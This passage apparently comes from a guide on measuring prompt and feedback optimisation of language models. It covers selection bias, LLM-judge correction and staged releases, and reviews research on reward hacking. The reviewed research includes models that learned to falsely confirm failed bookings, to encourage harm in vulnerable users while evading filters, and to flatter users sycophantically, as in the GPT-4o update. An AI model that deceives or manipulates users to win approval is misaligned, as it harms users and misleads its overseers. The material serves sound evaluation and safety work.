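| Used to work | 9,600 | 9,600 | 9,312 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,600 (96.0%) | 9,512 (95.1%) |

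On a test set made only of the old prompt's failures, the new prompt scores 50% and the old one 0%, even though the new prompt fails 88 more customers overall. The test leaves out the cases the old prompt handled correctly, so it can't detect any that the new prompt gets wrong.

A small sample of ordinary conversations can miss the damage. The new prompt has a 30% chance of breaking none of 40 conversations, but only about a 0.2% chance of breaking none of 200. The company can still include extra failures, but it should then weight each group's result by its share of real traffic, which here gives 4% × 50% + 96% × 97% = 95.1%. An unweighted test with equal numbers of failures and successes would instead show a rise from 50% to 73.5%.

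### How luck picks the winner

Suppose the optimiser writes 20 variants that all truly succeed 70% of the time, and tests each on 100 cases. The scores will differ by chance, and the expected score of the best is approximately

p + κ × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true success rate, n is the number of cases and κ is the average maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 variants, κ is about 1.87. The square root is 4.6 points, so the best variant should score about 79% although it is no better than the rest. With 1,000 cases, it should score about 73%.

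This assumes that the variants' errors are independent. In practice, all the variants run on the same cases and many share most of their text, so their scores tend to be too high or too low together. If half of the variance in their errors is common to all 20, the expected best score falls to about 76%.

Luck also matters when there is only one candidate. Suppose a rewrite lowers the true success rate by four points, and the measured difference has a standard error of four points. The rewrite will still score higher than the old prompt in about one test in six, and in those tests its measured success rate will be two points higher on average.

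Hu and Tang (2026) measured this effect in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions, classifying bank customers' requests and solving school mathematics problems. In each round, the model wrote four rewrites, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed selection set. Hu and Tang then tested the final instruction on 600 held-out cases. Its selection score was 13 to 20 points higher than its held-out accuracy with 16 selection cases, and 1 to 5 points higher with 256. In their exploratory runs, only 4–39% of the rewrites after the first round were real improvements, so the program had many chances to accept a bad one.

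They found the same problem in GEPA. The table shows how much its chosen prompt improved on the original, in percentage points, when GEPA had 16 validation cases.

| Task | Gain on the validation cases | Gain on 600 held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| TREC (types of question) | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 (bank requests) | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation cases, the two gains differed by at most three points. These figures apply to the scores GEPA uses to select prompts, not to the results in the original GEPA paper, which come from separate test sets.

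A small selection set consistently makes the developer's estimate of the gain less accurate, but it doesn't always produce a worse prompt. GEPA's held-out gains were no larger with 256 validation cases than with 16, probably because testing each candidate on fewer cases let it try about ten times as many for the same money. MIPROv2 did benefit from the larger set, gaining 11.4 held-out points on TREC instead of 5.8.

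Hu and Tang tried three ways of requiring stronger evidence before accepting each rewrite: a significance test, a threshold based on earlier runs, and a rule that the winner on one half of the cases must also win on the other half. None reliably beat keeping whichever prompt scored higher. On TREC, the significance test lowered the final gain by 7.4 points with one model and 12.3 with another, because it rejected many real improvements.

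Testing the first and latest instructions at the end on 64 unused cases removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as a typical gain. A developer needs a few hundred cases to detect an improvement of a few points.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate method for a developer with several good candidates. The developer fixes a shortlist of prompts, collects a new pool of cases and splits it at random many times. For each split, the developer uses one part to weight the prompts and the other to score the weighted mixture. The average score over all splits estimates how well the whole selection procedure works. However, with the setting in the paper's main experiments, a prompt that scores 80% gets a weight of only 52.5%, against 47.5% for one that scores 70%.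 The estimate is therefore close to the shortlist's average score and may understate how well the released prompt performs.

### Comparing the prompts case by case

The developer should run both prompts on the same held-out cases, so that hard cases count equally against both. Suppose that, out of 200 cases, the new prompt passes 18 that the old one failed and fails 8 that the old one passed. The net gain is 10 cases, or five percentage points.

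The other 174 cases had the same result under both prompts, so they don't help to decide which is better. If neither prompt were better, each of the 26 changed cases would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact version of McNemar's test asks how often 26 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 18 to 8:

p = 2 × P(at most 8 heads in 26 tosses) ≈ 0.08

Luck alone would produce such a split about 8% of the time, so the result misses the usual 5% threshold. The new prompt may well be better, and if the same rates held over 400 cases (36 fixed and 16 broken), p would be about 0.008. The number of changes matters as much as the net gain. The same five-point gain would give a p of 0.002 with ten cases fixed and none broken, but about 0.34 with 50 fixed and 40 broken.

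The test assumes that the developer has settled on one variant and is using fresh cases. Hu and Tang point out that the p-value is meaningless if the developer first picks the best of several variants or reuses the cases from the selection step.

Mitra and Mahmud gave this kind of comparison to their optimiser, GPT-5, which rewrote prompts for two smaller models in up to three rounds. From the second round on, GPT-5 received a list of the cases its last edit had fixed or broken, along with the smaller model's new wrong answers and the earlier text of the sections it had changed. The table shows the results on held-out cases for five of their nine combinations of benchmark and model. The p-values come from applying the exact test to their counts.

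| Benchmark | Task model | Cases | Fixed | Broken | Change in accuracy (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUPA (removing private details) | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38 | 10 | 0 | +26.3 | 0.002 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | GPT-4.1 Mini | 42 | 12 | 2 | +23.8 | 0.01 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | GPT-4.1 Mini | 393 | 17 | 8 | +2.3 | 0.11 |
| MMLU | GPT-4o mini | 393 | 31 | 23 | +2.0 | 0.34 |
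| Hearsay | GPT-4o mini | 49 | 8 | 9 | −2.0 | 1.00 |

Only the first two of the nine changes pass the 5% threshold. In the hearsay result, a third of the answers went from right to wrong or the reverse, although the overall score barely changed. Over the 17 runs that produced a new prompt, accuracy rose by 7.9 points on the validation cases and 5.2 on the held-out ones.

Mitra and Mahmud repeated the hearsay experiment five times with the list of fixed and broken cases and five times without it, to see whether the list helped. With the list, an average of 3.1 of the 25 training cases changed result in each round, compared with 5.2 without it. Accuracy on the held-out cases fell by 5.3 points with the list and 5.7 without it. The list seems to have made the edits less disruptive without making them more useful.

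Some of the changes are just the model's variation between runs. When Mitra and Mahmud reran an unchanged prompt on the 42 IFBench cases, one result changed, compared with ten when they ran an edited prompt. The travel company should run its old prompt twice to measure this variation, as Microsoft did by repeating its experiment on tool descriptions. It should also read every case that the new prompt breaks, because eight lost tickets are worse than eight overlong replies.

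### When a null result comes from the budget

Prompt optimisation can also look useless in a test because the optimiser had too few runs to find a better prompt. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) divided an agent's instructions into four parts, for its role, strategy, output format and self-correction. They used GEPA to optimise each part separately, with a small Qwen model doing household tasks in a text-based simulation. The table compares ways of using the optimiser's task runs. The original agent, with no added instructions, completed 64.2% of 134 held-out tasks.

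| Text that GEPA improved | Runs | Tasks completed | Fixed and broken tasks | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All instructions as one text | 64 | 64.2% | 2 and 2 | 0.62 |
| Four parts, 16 runs each | 64 | 65.7% | 3 and 1 | 0.62 |
| Self-correction only | 32 | 76.1% | 22 and 6 | 0.005 |
| Self-correction only | 64 | 72.4% | 21 and 10 | 0.07 |

Sixteen runs weren't enough for GEPA to test an edit on a few tasks and then on the full validation set, so all four parts stayed empty. When GEPA used its runs for self-correction alone, it found useful rules, such as not repeating an action that has had no effect. But on WebShop, a simulated online shop, it found none even with all 64 runs on self-correction.

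GEPA also gained nothing when it had all 64 runs for a single text, so the budget can't be the whole explanation. Asking the second model specifically for self-correction rules may have mattered just as much. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because Nguyen and colleagues used the same 134 tasks to identify self-correction as the valuable part and to confirm it. In another series with a larger budget, the gain was 5.2 points and not significant, and the original agent completed 67.2% of the tasks instead of 64.2%.

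If the travel company's optimiser reports no improvement, the company should first check the log to see whether the optimiser accepted any edits. With a small budget, the company would do better to work on the description of `refund_booking` alone than to divide the runs among three tools and the system prompt.

### Would the same rule in other words work?

A prompt may win because it contains a useful rule or because its exact wording happens to work well. In the second case, a colleague who later tidies up a sentence could undo the gain. To check, the developer can have a language model paraphrase the winning prompt a few times and run each version on the same cases. The flip rate is the share of results that differ from the original prompt's results. With 100 cases and four paraphrases, 36 differences out of 400 would be a flip rate of 9%.

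Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, included this in the optimiser's score. Their tasks included reading a patient's type of multiple sclerosis from medical notes. With equal weights, the score is

0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × flip rate

A prompt with 84% accuracy and a 14% flip rate scores 0.35, while one with 82% accuracy and a 5% flip rate scores 0.385, so the second ranks higher. Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that more accurate prompts were not always more stable. Optimising for both accuracy and stability lowered flip rates, though accuracy sometimes fell modestly. The researchers took failure examples from the same cases they used to score the candidate prompts, so the improvement could be smaller on new cases.

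A prompt can be stable but inaccurate. One that forbids all refunds, for example, might have a flip rate of zero. Stability also differs from consistency over repeated runs of the same text, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured in *Knowing How to Edit* by running each prompt ten times.

### Checking the judge

So far we have assumed that the company knows which conversations succeeded. If an LLM judge decides this, the company has to measure the judge's mistakes. People label a sample of answers as good or bad without seeing the judge's verdicts. The company then calculates the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of bad answers it fails.

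Suppose the judge passes 95% of good answers and fails 70% of bad ones, which means that it passes the other 30%. If θ is the true share of good answers, the judge's pass rate will be

pass rate = 0.95θ + 0.30(1 − θ)

An observed pass rate of 80% therefore implies that θ = (0.80 − 0.30) / 0.65, or about 77%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen devised for medical tests in 1978. In general,

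θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The judge also shrinks differences between prompts. A true improvement of ten points would raise its pass rate by only 6.5.

Overall agreement with people is a poor measure of a judge's quality. If 90% of answers are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 90% of the time but is useless for comparing prompts. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns about this case, in which the formula's denominator becomes zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge in live customer transactions that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. A failure rate near zero from such a judge is very weak evidence about the true rate.

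The corrected figure is also less precise than it looks. The standard error given by Lee and colleagues is

√[ P(1 − P)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where P is the judge's pass rate over n answers, q₀ is its specificity, measured on m₀ bad answers, and q₁ is its sensitivity, measured on m₁ good ones. If the judge grades 1,000 answers and people have labelled 100 good and 100 bad ones, the 95% interval around 77% runs from about 70% to 84%. Grading a million answers would narrow it only to about 71–83%, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the human labels.

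### Why optimisation can invalidate the correction

Lee and colleagues show that the correction is unbiased when the mix of good and bad answers changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. It therefore still works if the new prompt's only effect is to produce more good answers. But optimising against the judge can change its sensitivity and specificity, because the optimiser keeps any wording that raises the pass rate, including wording that makes bad answers more convincing.

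Suppose the old prompt gives good answers 70% of the time and the new one only 65%. The new prompt also makes the assistant end every conversation with a confident summary, and the judge now fails only 50% of the bad answers, down from 70%.

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Truly good answers | 70% | 65% |
| Judge's pass rate | 75.5% | 79.3% |
| Corrected with the old error rates | 70% | 76% |

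The corrected estimate rises by six points even though the true rate falls by five. A larger test with the same judge would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer.

Even without optimisation, researchers often have to assume that the error rates carry over. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured GPT-5.4's errors on pairs of comments that involved AI reviewers, then applied the same correction to pairs where both reviewers were human. It calls this assumption plausible but untested. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also notes that reusing a calibration for another model assumes that the judge behaves the same way on that model's answers.

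The travel company should therefore have people label a sample of answers from both the winning prompt and the old one, mixed so that the labellers can't tell which prompt produced each answer. Detecting a fall in the judge's specificity from 70% to 50% takes roughly 90 bad answers from each prompt. Using a different judge for the final test also helps, though two language models may both overrate confident summaries. If the bookings database can show whether the customer got the right ticket, the company should use it for that check and keep the judge for questions such as tone.

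### A bad line that passed its tests

On 16 April 2026, Anthropic released a change to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Claude Code had become wordy with a new model, Opus 4.7, so engineers added a line that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the change had gone through weeks of internal testing with no regressions in the evaluations.

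Users had already been complaining about Claude Code since early March, partly because of a lower default reasoning setting and a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning. While investigating, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

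A drop on one evaluation out of many could be chance, though finding it in two models makes that less likely. Anthropic also says the line caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, which a test of the line alone could have missed. It now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to this system prompt and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. For changes that might make the model less capable, it will add a waiting period and a gradual release.

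### Staged release and a live experiment

Offline tests can't cover requests that nobody has made yet or show how customers will respond to the new wording, so the travel company should release the winning prompt in stages and keep the old version ready. The first stage, with perhaps 1% of customers, is for catching serious failures. About 300 conversations are enough to reveal most failures that occur once in 100 conversations, but not one that occurs once in 5,000.

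The next stage is a randomised A/B test. Each customer should stay on the same version throughout, because someone who sees both may carry expectations from one to the other. Before the test starts, the company chooses the main outcome, the number of customers to include and the result that would make it switch back. If it checks the results every day and stops as soon as the difference looks significant, it will too often pick a version that isn't really better.

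The main outcome should be whether the bookings database holds the right ticket, with lost tickets, wrong refunds and transfers to staff as additional checks. A developer who measures only whether customers like the answers in a live experiment can approve a harmful change, as happened with GPT-4o in 2025. By the formula used earlier for ratings, detecting a rise from 78% to 80% in correct bookings takes about 6,500 conversations per prompt. If the company records the assignment probabilities, it can also use these conversations for later off-policy estimates.

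Selection bias affects live experiments too. If the company tries ten prompts a year and releases those with the best live results, the measured gains of the released prompts will be too high on average. Keeping 5% of customers on the old prompt for another month after release gives an estimate of the gain from conversations that did not influence the decision.

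## What happens when a model is optimised for users' reactions?

The travel company can look up each customer's ticket, but many developers have no record of what happened after a conversation ended. They do have clicks, and developers who keep whatever earns more clicks will usually get more. Other things may change too, including how often the assistant tells the truth.

The three main cases below come from Meta, a group of academic and independent researchers, and OpenAI. In each, developers changed the model's weights, not its prompt. In two studies from 2023, researchers also picked the highest-scoring of several finished answers, which doesn't change the weights. The next section covers whether rewriting prompts can do the same damage.

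### Goodhart failure

In a Goodhart failure, a proxy metric rises but the target outcome doesn't improve. The name comes from Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the metric further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the effect of pushing the metric depends on how the gap between metric and goal is distributed. Harm is more likely if very large gaps are not too rare.

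People who train language models often call this reward hacking. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) treat long-winded answers, flattery and invented reasoning as different ways of exploiting the same gap between what developers want and what they reward.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) divided Goodhart failures into four forms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise.

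In the *regressional* form, the metric is the target plus noise, so the best-scoring version is partly lucky, as described in the previous section. If luck accounts for half the variance in thumbs-up rates between versions of the travel assistant, and both luck and quality follow a bell curve, a version ten points above average owes only about five of those points to better bookings. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest form to handle, because a developer can discount the score in advance.

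In the *extremal* form, the metric tracks the target only within the usual range. In the company's logs, replies with one or two friendly sentences may go with correct bookings and satisfied customers. An optimised assistant might write ten friendly sentences, more than any logged reply contains, and make the departure time hard to find.

The *causal* form arises when something else produces both a high score and a good outcome. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a scoring model may learn to reward length, and optimisation then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, the travel assistant might say "Have a lovely trip" whenever it completes a booking, so customers often like messages with that phrase, but saying it more often wouldn't complete more bookings.

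In the *adversarial* form, the system manipulates how it is measured. For example, the booking tool fails, the assistant tells the customer that her seat is confirmed, and she clicks thumbs-up because she can't see the error. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training makes any reply that gets a thumbs-up more common. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes this form as unlikely in its own experiments, because the models of 2022 were too weak, and warns that its results might not hold for stronger models.

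### A proxy that is right about most answers

A proxy can track quality well overall and still give its highest score to the worst answer. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers to one request, where the proxy is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times an irrelevant feature that raters happened to reward.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
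|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Irrelevant feature | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Proxy | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| How often the original model gives it | 49% | 49% | 2% |

For the travel assistant, A might be a plain, complete confirmation, B a confirmation without the arrival time, and C an enthusiastic message that leaves the customer unsure which day she is flying.

Over the answers the original model gives, the correlation between proxy and quality is 0.88. A developer who checked the proxy on a sample of ordinary answers would conclude that it works, because C is too rare to spoil the correlation. Training then changes the probability of each answer according to the formula

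new probability ∝ old probability × e^(proxy / λ)

where ∝ means "proportional to" and a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. Gans gives the average quality at the two extremes, and the rows in between follow from his formula.

| λ | A | B | C | Average proxy | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.82 |
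| 0.03 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.620 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.55 |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

Mild optimisation does what the developer wants, since A replaces B. Once B is gone, C's tiny lead over A decides the result, and quality falls well below its starting point. The proxy rises in every row, so the developer can notice the problem only by checking the quality of the optimised model's answers.

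### Keeping users talking

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) at Meta and New York University compared several signals that were free to collect from the logs of BlenderBot, a chatbot that Meta had put online. They trained classifiers to predict whether a message would get any reply, a long reply or a joyful one. Without changing BlenderBot's weights, they had it write 20 candidate messages for each turn and used a classifier to pick the one with the highest predicted score.

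The second column below gives the share of comparisons in which crowdworkers preferred the new message minus the share in which they preferred the original chatbot's message.

| Signal | Lead over the original (points) | Controversial messages | Unfriendly messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user replies | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The reply has at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
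| The reply is joyful and has at least five words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Selecting for any reply made the chatbot more argumentative, possibly because people respond to provocation, and crowdworkers liked its messages no better than before. Selecting for joy halved the share of controversial messages, and crowdworkers liked the messages more, so optimising for reactions doesn't always make a chatbot worse. GPT-3.5 labelled the controversial and unfriendly messages. The percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 messages per row, so part of the rise from 17% to 24.5% could be chance. Pang and colleagues also note that a chatbot that avoids controversy may avoid serious subjects too.

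The number of messages per conversation would be a particularly bad target for the travel company, because a customer who has to ask three times for her ticket sends more messages than one who gets it at once.

### Agreeing with users

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants praised a text more if the user claimed to have written it. When the user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", they often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. On 98% of the questions, Claude 1.3 admitted to a mistake it hadn't made. If a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer at the start, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

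Sharma and colleagues tested whether human ratings encourage this, using 15,000 pairs of answers that paid raters had compared. GPT-4 described how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and a statistical model used these features to predict which answer the rater preferred. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

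More optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the researchers used the scoring model from Claude 2's training to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. During the reinforcement learning that changed Claude 2's weights, two kinds became more common. Repeating a user's mistake without correcting it became more common during reinforcement learning but less common when the scoring model picked the answers. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so it must have other sources as well.

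The scoring model's ratings depended heavily on how an answer corrected the user. For 266 common misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user against a bare correction and a correction with an explanation. The model scored the agreeable answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeable answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, even though they didn't hold the mistaken beliefs.

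These assistants are several generations old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones. But the incentive appears to remain. In the 2026 analysis of rated Claude conversations described earlier, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when the assistant might be distorting their beliefs.

### Meta trains a chatbot to earn hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to mark it with a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About 0.1% of messages get one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used these reactions to train the weights of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

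They chose hearts partly because hearts were correlated with retention, which means that a new user is still active 8 to 14 days after the first visit. A user whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. Odds are the probability of staying divided by the probability of leaving, so 8% higher odds would raise a 50% chance to about 52%. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but the correlation doesn't show that hearts cause retention. People who enjoy the chatbot may both give hearts and come back, in which case persuading them to give more hearts would not improve retention.

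A smaller model then learned from a million examples to predict whether a message would get a heart. To test it, Han and colleagues ran ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts and compared each version's average predicted score with the change in how often its messages got hearts in a live A/B test. The correlation was 0.95, so Meta can estimate before a release whether a new version will get more or fewer hearts.

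However, nobody had trained those ten versions directly to earn hearts. As in Gans's example, a high correlation on ordinary answers doesn't guarantee that the predictor will be right about the answers that optimisation produces. Han and colleagues already knew that the predictor was poor at telling true statements from false ones, and that it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals because users seldom give a refusal a heart. Filtering the training data barely reduced the problem with refusals, so they relied on a separate safety score to counteract it.

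Training combined three scores, weighting helpfulness at 0.7, safety at 0.3, and predicted hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The three weights for hearts produced three versions of the chatbot. At each step the model wrote four answers and learned from the best, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Meta then assigned users at random to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

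| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongly refused requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gains are about 97 and 280 extra hearts per million messages, over a baseline of roughly 1,000. The smaller gain is uncertain even with so much traffic. Its 95% interval runs from about 1% to 19%, compared with about 19% to 37% for the larger gain.

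The helpfulness score comes from another model, which learned from expert raters' choices between pairs of answers. On the usual scale for such models, the 0.25 drop at the higher weight means raters would prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time. Safety violations rose by more than a tenth at both weights.

### "Bye! Sending Love!"

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks, while answers stayed about the same length. When a user mentioned having a bad day, the original chatbot asked what was wrong. A high-scoring answer from the version with a weight of 0.1 added that tough times are temporary and offered a list of resources. Among the chatbot's ten most common uses, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

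The model also learned to say goodbye. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because people often give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. The version with a weight of 0.3 used phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" far too often. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time. In another example, the model answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. Both trained versions ended messages with a follow-up question about half as often as the original did.

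This is a causal Goodhart failure. A good conversation leads to both a goodbye and a heart, so the two are correlated in the logs, but saying goodbye early doesn't make a conversation good. The travel assistant could learn to say goodbye before it has found the customer a flight.

### Meta's case for the method

The usual alternative is to pay experts to rate answers using researchers' guidelines. Han and colleagues argue that these experts may not want what everyday users want, and that hearts come from users themselves. They don't claim that hearts measure satisfaction directly, and they recommend using the predictor only alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because on its own it would mainly reward a positive tone.

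They consider the version with a weight of 0.1 a healthy balance because it received more hearts with a small loss of helpfulness and no repetitive goodbyes. In their experience, trying several weights limits the damage effectively. They also suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer already scores high on helpfulness, which should allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not at the start.

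This argument is partly persuasive. If expert raters really have different tastes from users, a fall in a score based on the raters' choices doesn't prove that users got worse help. But the rise in hearts isn't proof of better help, particularly when the predictor is poor at telling true from false. Safety violations also rose as much in the milder version as in the stronger one, and the milder version's use of "bye" nearly tripled. Hearts may be a reasonable guide to tone in a chatbot that people use for company, but the travel company could learn very little from them about whether its customers have tickets.

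### An assistant that hides failed bookings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether optimising for thumbs-up ratings can also produce lies and manipulation, which are more serious than unwanted goodbyes. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round, the researchers trained the model's weights towards the best-rated answers and away from the worst, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

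They used four settings:

- **Therapy:** a user wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approves of encouragement.
- **Booking:** the assistant tries to book a ticket, but the tool returns an error that the user can't see.
- **Advice:** a user is unsure whether to try something harmful. If the assistant's answer leads them to do it, they have a good experience and may rate its later messages more highly.
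- **Politics:** a user's question reveals a political opinion, and the user approves of agreement.

Harmful behaviour appeared or increased in all four settings within a few rounds. The therapy assistant learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft, and the political assistant learned to agree with extreme views. The advice assistant left out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead.

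The booking setting most resembles the travel assistant. Simulated users tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant admitted an error, and the model learned three ways to avoid admitting one. It told users that the booking had succeeded, cast doubt on the trip (e.g. by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather), or asked for more details as if it had never tried to book. In the Lisbon case, the assistant reported a wrong result as good news by accident, whereas here training on approval taught the model to do so regularly.

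### Targeting a vulnerable minority

In the first experiments, harmful answers could win over every simulated user. This is plausible for bookings, where no user can see the tool's error, but less so for therapy, where many people would resent encouragement to take drugs. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a group in which only a small share of users were vulnerable. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot.

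Even when only 2% of users were in this group, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It did so even without descriptions that called them gullible. An invented example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose honest advice pleases 80% of ordinary users and 20% of vulnerable users, while encouragement pleases 10% of ordinary users and 90% of vulnerable users.

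| The assistant | Ordinary users pleased (98% of users) | Vulnerable users pleased (2% of users) | All users pleased |
|---|---|---|---|
| is honest with everyone | 80% | 20% | 78.8% |
| encourages everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| encourages only vulnerable users | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

Encouraging everyone would lower ratings sharply, so training moves away from it. Encouraging only vulnerable users earns the highest approval of the three. The developer would see approval rise by 1.4 points and would probably find nothing wrong in a random sample of conversations, because 98 out of 100 would contain good advice.

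### Safeguards that helped or backfired

Williams, Carroll and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly decreased. But the trained models scored better on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on these tests would have been falsely reassured. The tests were also poor at detecting harmful behaviour, since models trained with only 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model.

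The second safeguard was an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, which removed harmful conversations from the training data. The researchers tried four versions of this filter: one with a general instruction, one with a list of principles, one with a five-point scale of harm, and one that also used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best.

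In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, which the judge often failed to recognise as harmful. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge recognised the harmful answers and removed many of them, but the model still learned to give such answers because borderline cases remained in the training data.

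The travel company would find a false confirmation straight away by checking its database. The same check might miss an assistant that discourages customers from travelling, because a customer who has decided not to travel doesn't expect a booking. To find these cases, the company would have to count everyone who asked for a booking and left without one, then read some of their conversations.

Reading the model's reasoning may not be enough to find the problem. When Williams, Carroll and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful answers as good for the user. Written reasoning doesn't necessarily reflect how a model reaches its answer, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion about what these models intended.

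### Limits of the simulations

These experiments involved no real people, and the researchers chose settings where they expected problems. They describe the advice setting, in which harmful choices turn out well for the user, as unrealistic. They tested the 2% condition only in the therapy setting, where the background descriptions gave the model many clues about who was vulnerable. An assistant may have less information about real customers, unless it stores notes from earlier conversations.

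The models were also small. The researchers got similar results with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but today's commercial models are far more capable. A stronger model might follow its safety training more reliably, or it might be better at identifying users who are easy to please, and we can't tell which from these experiments. The conversations lasted only one or two turns. In exploratory runs of up to ten turns, training was unstable and harm did not increase significantly.

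Williams, Carroll and colleagues reply that the users don't have to be typical, since a small minority who reward harmful answers may be enough. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing real people that wrong answers to factual and coding questions were right. The simulations are therefore good evidence that optimising for approval can teach a model to deceive, but they don't measure how often this happens in real products.

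### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a real product is a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

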